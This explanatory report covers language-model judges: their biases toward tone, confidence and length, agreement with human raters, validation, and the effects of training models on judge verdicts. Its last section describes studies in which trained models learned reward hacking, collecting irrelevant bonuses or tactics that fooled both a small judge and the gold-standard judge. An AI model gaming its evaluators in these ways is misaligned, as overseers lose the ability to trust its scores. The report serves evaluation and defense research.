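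The better answer lost 55 to 77 points with the 2026 judges when it was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which was the largest effect. The same rewrite of the worse answer changed little, because that answer was already losing. One angry version of a sum about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Most readers would probably prefer the calm answer too. Some rewrites reversed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that some of them made the answer worse in ways other than tone. Lukassen and colleagues had no human ratings of the rewrites to check this.

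They also made one change that should reverse the verdict, replacing the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but keeping its correct final result. Beyond what chance would explain, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react in 35 cases out of 100, and the 2026 judges in only 2 to 10. The nonsense was blatant, with dragons and unicorn horns in a calculation of the price of a pen, so the result is only weak evidence of how the judges handle subtle errors.

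### Hesitant and confident wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that", which did not change whether an answer was correct. Most of the judges marked down answers with either kind of phrase, and they penalised doubt more than confidence.

In one test, judges saw a reference answer and marked single answers as correct or incorrect. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral wording but only 48% after the researchers added doubt. The larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 95% to 92%. In a separate test, adding doubt to a stronger model's answers moved more than 30% of preferences to a weaker model. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect shrank as models grew, so current judges may do much better. (The next section covers how people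 respond to confident wording.)

### Does comparing answers amplify these effects?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue that style sways language-model judges more when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then told o3-mini to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering while leaving facts and errors alone. Averaged over four open-weight judges, about 35% of preferences switched to the rewritten answer under pairwise comparison, compared with about 9% when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

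The three rewrites had nearly identical effects in pairwise comparison (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which is odd for such different changes. This may be because o3-mini improved the writing in general, and the experiment had no neutral rewrite to rule this out. A general improvement would not explain the gap between the two formats, however, since both used the same rewrites.

A second test used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases, while scores given to each answer separately were equal in 85% to 93%. Equal scores can also mean that a scale is too coarse to detect a real difference. But separate scoring still identified the better answer when the other one broke a rule and had an assertive tone. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the worse answer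 broke only one or two of the three rules.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* found a similar mismatch without altering any answers. When GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of answers separately, the scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. It still picked winners when comparing the answers in pairs, but many of its choices changed when it repeated the comparisons.

One argument for pairwise comparison is that it helps a judge notice real differences. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested pairwise comparison and separate scoring on 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and on 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. On the LLMBar pairs, separate scoring was more accurate for all five judges, by 2 to 16 points. On MT-Bench, pairwise comparison was more accurate for four of the five, including GPT-4, whose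 accuracy was 68% with pairs and 55% with separate scores. Separate whole-number scores often tie, which could explain some of that gap, but pairwise comparison also did better on 358 chat pairs where the researchers used finer scores.

Comparing two answers is useful when both are honest attempts, but risky when one reads well and has a hidden fault. A confidently stated falsehood creates this risk, which is a reason to grade each answer separately on the first two criteria. Separate grading also produces more of the ties that the rubric's lower criteria depend on.

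Jeong and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw that should have ruled out the answer it chose. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer in a separate call and then compare the two using both assessments. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68% to 78%. Asking for two separate assessments in a single call raised it by less than one point, so the gain came from assessing each answer without the other in the prompt. PREPAIR lowered the same judge's accuracy on MT-Bench by 3 points.

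All these comparisons of the two formats used judges from 2025 or earlier, mostly from 2024, so the size of the gap for current judges is uncertain.

### Length control

Researchers can use existing verdicts to estimate what the verdicts would have been if the answers had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version of this method for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then averages the predictions with the length difference removed.

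Here is a simplified example. A new chatbot beats the old one on 260 of 400 questions, a win rate of 65%. On 100 questions its answers are 50 words shorter, and it wins 50 of them. On the other 300 they are 150 words longer, and it wins 210, or 70%. Let d be the length difference in hundreds of words, and let

log-odds of a win = a + b × d

The log-odds are 0 for a win rate of 50% and 0.847 for 70%, so

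a − 0.5b = 0

a + 1.5b = 0.847

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 0.42, so a = 0.21. Setting d to zero leaves only a, so the length-controlled win rate is 1/(1+exp(−0.21)), or 55%. About two thirds of the new chatbot's apparent lead is therefore associated with its longer answers. This estimate is less certain than the raw figure because it depends heavily on the 100 shorter answers, and its 95% range is about 48% to 63%.

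If the new chatbot had never written a short answer, the formula would still give a number, but only by extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them.

Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena records what visitors prefer, so this doesn't show that the corrected win rates are closer to the truth. The kind of regression used for length control can also include counts of headings, lists and bold text. Remeli and Hardt included these counts and found that style hardly affected their rankings.

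### Length and caution under the ranked rubric

Length control treats any advantage that goes with length as bias, but under this rubric some of that advantage is deserved. Suppose a question has eight main points, and each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being true. A short answer makes 10 claims and covers five points, while a long one makes 30 claims and covers all eight. The long answer should win on truthfulness, and its errors count against it only if they undermine a main point.

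If both answers cover all eight points, the comparison depends on whether they contain false claims. The short answer has a 60% chance of containing none, and the long one only 21%. Length therefore helps an answer until it has covered the main points, but after that each extra claim adds a risk of error.

To correct the truthfulness verdicts for length, a developer should add the difference in the number of main points the two answers cover to the regression. If the judge counted the points correctly, the length term then measures the effect of extra words when both answers cover the same number of points. The verdicts on untruthful content don't need this correction, because the length of an answer doesn't change whether a statement in it is false.

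The ranking also limits the harm from some of the biases above. In Lukassen and colleagues' padding and tone tests, both answers were true and complete, so a judge applying this rubric correctly would go on to compare helpfulness, where clarity is a legitimate reason to choose. But style could still affect the truthfulness grade and end the comparison before the judge considers helpfulness.

Suppose two answers describe the same evidence about a new drug, but one adds a confident prediction that the evidence doesn't support. A reader who has to make a decision may find the confident answer more helpful. The cautious answer should still win, because the two tie on truthfulness and it has fewer misleading claims. But if the judge gives the confident answer one extra grade for truthfulness because it sounds more knowledgeable, the two no longer tie, and the misleading prediction never counts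 against it.

The sample prompt treats doubt about settled facts differently. Asked for the first prime number above 50, one answer gives 53 but expresses uncertainty, and another confidently gives 51. Under the prompt's rules, a fact stated with doubt doesn't count as conveyed, so both answers score 0 for truthfulness. The hesitant answer wins because it contains no falsehood, but it would lose to a plain "53". Some of what the 2024 experiment counts as bias is therefore a deliberate rule in this prompt.

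### Instructions to ignore length and style

Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore length, but the 2026 judges still penalized padding. Tripathi and colleagues told judges to consider only the formatting rules and to ignore length, yet the two smallest judges often preferred the wordier answer. Telling judges to ignore length therefore doesn't guarantee that it has no effect. The instruction may reduce the effect, but neither study ran the same test without the instruction. Soumik recommends either telling judges to disregard formatting or making it uniform beforehand, but didn't test either approach.

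Other changes to the prompt had mixed results. Asking for step-by-step analysis lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a five-criterion rubric and judging in both orders undid most or all of that improvement. The combination also moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The rubric included completeness, which may have encouraged the judges to reward longer answers. The sample prompt also combines reasoning with a rubric, so it could have the same effect.

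A program can strip the markdown from both answers before the judge sees them. Unlike a model's rewrite, this leaves the words unchanged, though tables and code may become harder to read. Length has no equivalent fix, so the developer has to measure its effect. One way is to have a model pad 50 or more answers, check that no claim has changed, and have the judge grade both versions with and without the instruction. The grades for truthfulness and freedom from falsehood should stay the same, but a small drop in helpfulness is reasonable.

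## Comparisons with human raters

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. But a figure such as "85% agreement" can come from several kinds of comparison, and the raters may have missed a false claim or preferred the more confident answer.

### What agreement can mean

A developer can compare a judge with a single rater, the majority of several raters, experts, or a ranking of models based on many people's votes, and the same judge will score differently on each comparison. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular answer in a pair 80% of the time. A judge that always picks that answer will agree with a single rater on 80% of pairs and with the majority of three raters on about 90%. Two raters will agree with each other on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). So a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another simply because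 its verdicts vary less.

Agreement with experts means more if the experts did something that ordinary raters didn't. The finance professionals, for example, marked answers to questions they had written and solved themselves. Agreement on a ranking is easiest to achieve because errors in individual verdicts partly cancel out.

Raw agreement also depends on how often each verdict occurs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

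kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept the same overall share of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose a new chatbot is much better than the old one, and a person and a judge both compare 200 pairs of answers:

| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new | 150 | 15 |
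| Person prefers old | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 170 pairs, or 85%. Each of them prefers the new chatbot 82.5% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71, and

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A judge that always chose the new chatbot would agree with the human rater on 82.5% of pairs, but its kappa would be 0. If each chatbot won half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

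Kappa can be very low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If a person and a judge each call 95 of 100 pairs ties and agree on 92 pairs, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. But the low kappa in this example partly reflects the judge's poor performance, since it found only one of the five pairs on which the person saw a difference. Publishing the table of counts is safest, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

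### The 21-judge study and MT-Bench

The June 2026 study by Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. It reports both 85% and 0.48 for the judges' agreement with MT-Bench's human labels. When the judges repeated the same comparisons, their agreement with themselves was much higher, averaging 0.94 on a similar scale.

The 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.48 seem to describe different sets of pairs. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties. The study reports that about one third agreement would be expected by chance on MT-Bench, as it would be with three equally common verdicts. At that rate, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would mean 65% agreement. The kappa most likely includes the ties. If so, most of the gap comes from how judges and people handle ties, and little of it from chance agreement. The gap is also much smaller on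 the study's other two collections, JudgeBench and RewardBench, whose labels contain no ties.

The original MT-Bench results from 2023 support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. The table gives the results for the first question in each conversation. The kappas are calculated from the middle column, with an expected agreement of 33%.

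| Comparison | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties | Kappa with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% | 0.49 |
| Two people | 81% | 63% | 0.45 |

Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. Raters who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its judgment. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably overlooked something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of something false.

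By this measure the best judges of early 2026 agree with people about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023. That doesn't mean judges have stopped improving. People agree with each other no better than this on MT-Bench, so it can't show much improvement. JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, separates the same judges clearly:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, no ties | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
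|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could easily pick one that is poor at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so GPT-5.4 in particular might do better in normal use.

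### A million preferences about long answers

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, whereas *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. It draws on three existing collections: SHP-2, Chatbot Arena, and a set of long answers that experts and non-experts had compared. SHP-2 is by far the largest and comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Its preferences are inferred from votes rather than side-by-side comparisons. A comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than another one but still got a higher score. People can upvote a comment because it is funny or because they share its opinion, and an upvote doesn't show that they checked anything.

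Many of the original prompts didn't call for a long answer, so the researchers had Llama 4 filter them. In a test on 100 questions, 92% of those it accepted were suitable, but it also rejected about 40% of the suitable ones.

They then scored about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine criteria and fitted a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the differences in score. The table shows the weight of each criterion in the regression.

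| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

On pairs held back for testing, this simple model predicted the human preference 68.3% of the time. The figure was 69.4% for GPT-4o, 68.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these differences are small enough to be chance. Defining the nine criteria in GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy only to 69.8%. The simple model relied on prompted language models for its coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency scores, so the comparison doesn't show that a formula can replace a language model. The comparison also includes no judge from 2026.

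The weight for factuality is very low. Most of the scores run from 1 to 5, and each weight is the change in the log-odds of winning for a one-point lead. If two answers are otherwise equal, a four-point lead in coherence gives an answer a 91% chance of being preferred, while a four-point lead in factuality gives it 55%. Readers may care more about facts than the weight suggests, because the researchers measured factuality with VeriScore, an automatic tool, and any errors it makes would push the weight towards zero. The criteria also overlap, which may explain the negative weight for relevance. Still, a judge can predict these preferences about as well as GPT-4o while giving almost no weight to factuality.

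Jahan and colleagues also tested the three judges for bias. When a judge compared every pair among three answers, its preferences formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini. Swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but this is a weak test of position bias because verdicts that change from right to wrong can offset those that change from wrong to right.

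When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini's counts were 248 and 184, and Llama 4's were 232 and 199. This suggests a bias toward longer answers, but random errors would produce the same pattern if people had preferred the shorter answer in most pairs.

The last test altered words in ways chosen to fool a smaller model. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6% of its original value, and misspelling them lowered it by 10.7%, or about 7 percentage points. Under a rubric that puts truth first, misspellings should affect only helpfulness, unless they make a claim unreadable.

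### Lawyers comparing and scoring legal work

People may give better verdicts when they compare two answers than when they score one against a list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work to be judged, following instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either compared three pieces of work in pairs or scored them against a detailed rubric that other legal experts had written.

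| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the better level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The lawyers' choices look far more reliable in the first row than in the second because the first row pools many judgments. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 pairwise judgments per task. If each judgment is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. For a developer who needs one verdict on one pair, 67% is the relevant figure.

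Length explains much of the advantage. The better work was usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker pieces to be longer than the better ones and collected another 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the pairwise choices' advantage over chance is associated with length. Removing that part would lower the pairwise figure from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%, which has no similar correction. Longer legal work may be better because it covers more exceptions, so the length effect isn't necessarily all bias.

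The rubrics may have been too coarse, since work at two different levels got the same score on about three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues did not test a pairwise comparison guided by a rubric, which is what the sample prompt asks for. They also didn't vary truthfulness on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about whether lawyers are better at finding false claims when they compare answers.

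Pairwise choices also did better than rubric scores for all eight language-model graders in the study. GPT-5.4's deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material cancelled out the extra points that better work had earned. Removing the deductions improved its rankings substantially but made little difference to the lawyers' rankings. A ranked rubric limits this cancelling.

The lawyers did not all apply the same standard either. A lawyer's preferred level matched that of the majority of the other lawyers on the same task 66.2% of the time, with a 95% range of 62% to 71%. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the work, which probably lowered this figure.

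### How much one person's ratings reveal about another's

In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also made an overall choice. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used these ratings to measure how much people differ, with no language model involved. It applied the strict dominance rule from TradeoffBench.

The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice on 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%) when it used that rater's own ratings of the criteria, and on 780 (28.8%) when it used the average of the other three raters' ratings. Using a single other rater's ratings, on a slightly smaller set, produced almost the same increase, so averaging was not the cause. Of the 80 raters, 73 had fewer contradictions when the rule used their own ratings, and none had more.

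The 0.6% could reflect the halo effect described earlier rather than careful rating. Someone who likes an answer may mark it up on every criterion, and the rule will then automatically agree with their overall choice. The 28.8% is more useful for testing judges, because a judge could grade every criterion exactly as three people did on average, apply the rule perfectly, and still disagree with a fourth person's overall choice more than a quarter of the time. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, since these comparisons leave out overall ties and pairs on which the criteria conflict. The 28.8% also combines three criteria, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about facts.

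### Confident wording and human raters

People judge facts less well when a text sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to mark errors in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusals to do the task lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it far less.

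The workers' general impression of a text also affected their marks for factual errors. Some pairs included a text written for a different request, and workers marked it as less factual even though being off topic did not make its claims less true.

A second experiment used 1,500 texts, including some from models with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for the assertive texts. Workers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

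The researchers who did the fact-checking were also testing their own hypothesis, so a replication with independent fact-checkers would be more convincing. The models date from 2023, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes. Their remaining errors are harder to notice, which may make the problem worse for raters who don't look anything up.

### When a judge should disagree with people

A judge that puts truthfulness first should sometimes disagree with ordinary raters. Suppose that in 10% of pairs, raters prefer an answer without noticing a false claim that should have made them choose the other one. A judge that catches every such claim can agree with them on at most 90% of pairs, while a judge that misses them all could reach 100%. A developer who then chose the judge with the higher agreement would choose the worse one.

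Human ratings can serve as a standard for truthfulness only if the raters check facts. Even careful raters may not have done this; WebGPT's contractors, for example, didn't have to research the claims they rated.

Labels meant to record facts need checking too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap typed decision model. A team member reviewed the cases where either judge disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 of 240 short answers with supporting evidence, and the reviewer found that the evidence didn't support the label in 24 of those cases. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's accuracy on the 240 answers from 87% to 98%.

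Reviewing only the cases where the judge and the label disagree favours the judge, because the reviewer never sees the errors they share. Li, Miao and colleagues added 20 control cases. A developer should likewise send the reviewer a random sample of cases where the two agree.

### A validation procedure

A developer can start with about 300 questions typical of the judge's real work and collect two answers to each. The three criteria need different kinds of human work:

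| Criterion | What people do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | List the main points from reliable sources before reading the answers, then grade both | Agreement on the winner or tie, with kappa |
| Untruthful content | Look up each factual claim | Share of false claims the judge caught, and share of true claims it wrongly flagged |
| Helpfulness | Intended readers compare the answers, knowing which claims are false | Agreement with the readers, and among the readers |

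*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a suitable task for the second row. Raters searched online and marked each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its factual claims were, and raters could skip sentences they couldn't assess. Some raters had help from an AI assistant. For validation, that assistant should not be the judge or a closely related model, because the two may make the same factual errors.

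Two people should check each pair independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. If a check takes half an hour, the first two people will need about 300 hours in total for 300 pairs. That much time is a good reason to have ordinary readers judge helpfulness and use fact-checkers only for the first two criteria.

The second row gives two rates because a judge that rarely finds fault can still have high overall agreement. Suppose the checkers find serious falsehoods in 60 of 600 answers, and the judge flags 24 of those and 10 of the others. It agrees with the checkers on 92% of all answers but catches only 40% of those with serious falsehoods. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports this pattern in feedback on faulty computer programs. Most of the 14 models in the study approved nearly all the feedback, whether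 or not it was right.

Each figure needs a confidence interval. For 85% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points with 100 pairs, ±4 with 300 and ±2 with 1,000. If a program stops as soon as one criterion settles a pair, the lower criteria get much smaller samples. In the earlier example, truthfulness settled 60% of pairs and untruthful content another 25%, so only 45 of 300 pairs would reach helpfulness, with a margin of about ±10 points. It is therefore better to have the judge grade all three criteria on every pair during validation, even if it won't do so later.

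Kappa is less precise than raw agreement. In the 200-pair example with a kappa of 0.48, the 95% range is about 0.31 to 0.65. Such ranges usually come from the *bootstrap*, in which a program draws questions at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original, and then recalculates kappa. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. It should draw whole questions rather than individual verdicts, because verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

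A random sample may contain few serious falsehoods, so a developer may want to add difficult cases. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, balanced its 300 validation items across low, middle and high scores. This made the test harder than ordinary use, and the judges' scores averaged 0.21 points lower than people's. Results from a balanced sample don't predict how well judges and people will agree in ordinary use unless the developer reweights them to match the usual mix of scores.

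People can also check enough answers to correct a judge's averages. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* used about 200 hours of human annotation to fit a regression that adjusts for judges' tendency to approve everything. The largest error in its estimates was 1.2%, half that of the best panel of judges. The regression corrects a system's overall rate but does not correct individual verdicts.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge is a poor substitute for human checks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that repeated verdicts add little when their errors are correlated. It recommends that developers report results for subsets of the data, tests for bias, estimates of how often errors coincide, and logs of the whole procedure.

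### Referring uncertain cases to people

After validation, people can check the cases on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. One way to find these cases is to use the judge's confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its highest probability exceeded a threshold and otherwise asked GPT-6. In a test on 1,610 pairs, the system sent 31% to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. A developer could send uncertain cases to people in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

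The share of uncertain cases is hard to predict. On two new sets of questions, the same approach passed 74% of pairs on, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved only a quarter of the cost. Developers should therefore choose the threshold using their own data. With about 100 labelled cases, allowing for sampling error when choosing the threshold cut the risk of losing more than 2 points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

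A judge can report high confidence in a wrong verdict. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On 200 open-ended answers with no reference or evidence, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched human labels of false content only 54% to 56% of the time, while their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. These judges gave no written reasoning, so a current model using the sample prompt may do better. But many developers need to judge long answers without a reference, and for these, high stated confidence is not a good reason to skip human review.

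Cases can also be chosen by looking for conflicts between criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and chose an overall winner. A simple average of the criterion ratings gave 26,710 verdicts, 487 of which had the opposite winner from the person's overall choice. The researchers selected the verdicts that could change if the criteria were weighted moderately differently. These made up 8.3% of all verdicts but included 54% of the opposite ones. The ratings came from people. If a language model supplied them instead, its grading errors would add mistakes that this method might miss.

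Some verdicts from a ranked rubric are similarly fragile, even though it has no weights to vary. If answer A leads by one grade on truthfulness and answer B leads on both other criteria, one grading mistake can reverse the verdict. People should review these pairs first, along with pairs where the truthfulness result changes when the answers are swapped and pairs with an important claim that the judge couldn't verify.

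They should also check a random sample of the remaining verdicts, since a judge that is confidently wrong about a fact may trigger none of these rules. If they check 150 and find no mistakes, the error rate among all the remaining verdicts is probably below 2%.

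## What happens when models are trained on the judge's verdicts

A wrong verdict distorts one result in an evaluation, but in training it also changes the model's later answers, which the same judge then evaluates.

### From verdicts to training

In the simplest method, a developer samples several answers to each question, has the judge compare them in pairs, and saves the winner and loser of each pair. A training program then makes the winners more probable and the losers less probable. The usual choice is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimises this loss for each pair:

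loss = −log(1/(1+exp(−β × m)))

Here m is how much training has raised the winner's log-probability minus how much it has raised the loser's, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry formula again. At the start of training, m is 0 for every pair, so every pair counts equally. The saved pair doesn't record which criterion decided it, so a win because the other answer contained a dangerous falsehood counts the same as a win for clearer headings.

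In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a new group of answers to each question throughout training. Each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. With a pairwise judge, the reward can be an answer's win rate against the rest of its group. Comparing every pair in a group of eight in both orders takes 56 judgments, while scoring each answer separately takes eight.

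### How a small bias grows

Suppose 10% of a model's answers have a feature that has nothing to do with quality. When only one of two answers has it, the judge picks that answer 55% of the time. A test on 100 such pairs has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so it could easily miss this bias. Now suppose the developer repeatedly samples two answers per question and retrains the model to write like the winners. If f is the share of answers with the feature, its share among the winners is

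f + 0.1 × f × (1 − f)

One round raises the share only from 10% to 10.9%, but it reaches 51% after 23 rounds and 94% after 50.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a larger judge's scores plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or a fixed format. In six of eight runs the model learned to collect the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Training without a bonus raised the model's score on HealthBench from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large, since the study counts any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. The model would probably take longer to start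 exploiting a smaller one.

### Reasoning judges and the gold standard

A model is *reward hacking* when it raises its reward without doing the task better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring can prevent this. They treated the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, either directly or after written reasoning. Each judge supplied the rewards for training models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

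Judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold standard about equally well before they were used in training, but they had very different effects on the models trained with them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 0.88 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached 0.89. Most models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose for a time and then fell sharply. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each question, written by the gold standard, raised its agreement to 0.90 but did not prevent reward hacking either.

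The gap largely closed with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, and models trained with them scored very highly with both their own judge and the gold standard. This depended on long reasoning. Judges that reasoned for about 40 tokens allowed much more reward hacking than judges that reasoned for nearly 1,000. It also depended on training the judges on the gold standard's reasoning, since the gap returned when they were trained only on its scores.

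However, the high scores did not mean better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it had learned tactics for getting high scores from the small judge, and that these tactics also worked on the gold standard. They worked on a separate benchmark too, where GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs. The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored about 90% on creative writing there, ahead of Gemini 2.5. Training on pairwise verdicts led to the same problem and took about six times as long.

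A common safeguard is to grade the model's answers with a second judge during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. The warning sign is one score rising while the other falls, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. This check would not have flagged a problem with the reasoning judges in the March 2026 study, because both scores rose together. Stricter instructions can expose some of the inflation. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded the answers more strictly. A developer still needs people to read and fact-check a sample of answers during training, even when every judge's scores are rising.

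### Training with a priority order

OpenAI put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training data because it feared needless refusals. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) puts trustworthiness first. In its method, Self-Priority Alignment, a model writes several answers to a question, scores them on honesty or harmlessness and on helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. The method picks the winner of each training pair by honesty or harmlessness, and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

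On a set of questions about honesty, training raised the average score GPT-4o gave Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 6.30 to 7.75 out of 10 for honesty and from 7.75 to 7.83 for helpfulness. When the researchers trained the model on one collection of risky requests and tested it on another, WildGuard, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, the side effect OpenAI had feared. Training the model to imitate the winning answers, without using the losing ones, reduced helpfulness on WildGuard even more, from 6.09 to 3.20.

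These experiments are a weak test of the order. The method keeps a question only if the improved answer beats every draft on both criteria, so the two criteria never conflict in pairs that include the improved answer. It also gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in total score. If one answer is a point more honest and a point less helpful than the other, the totals are equal and the pair has no effect on training.

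### A price on falsehood

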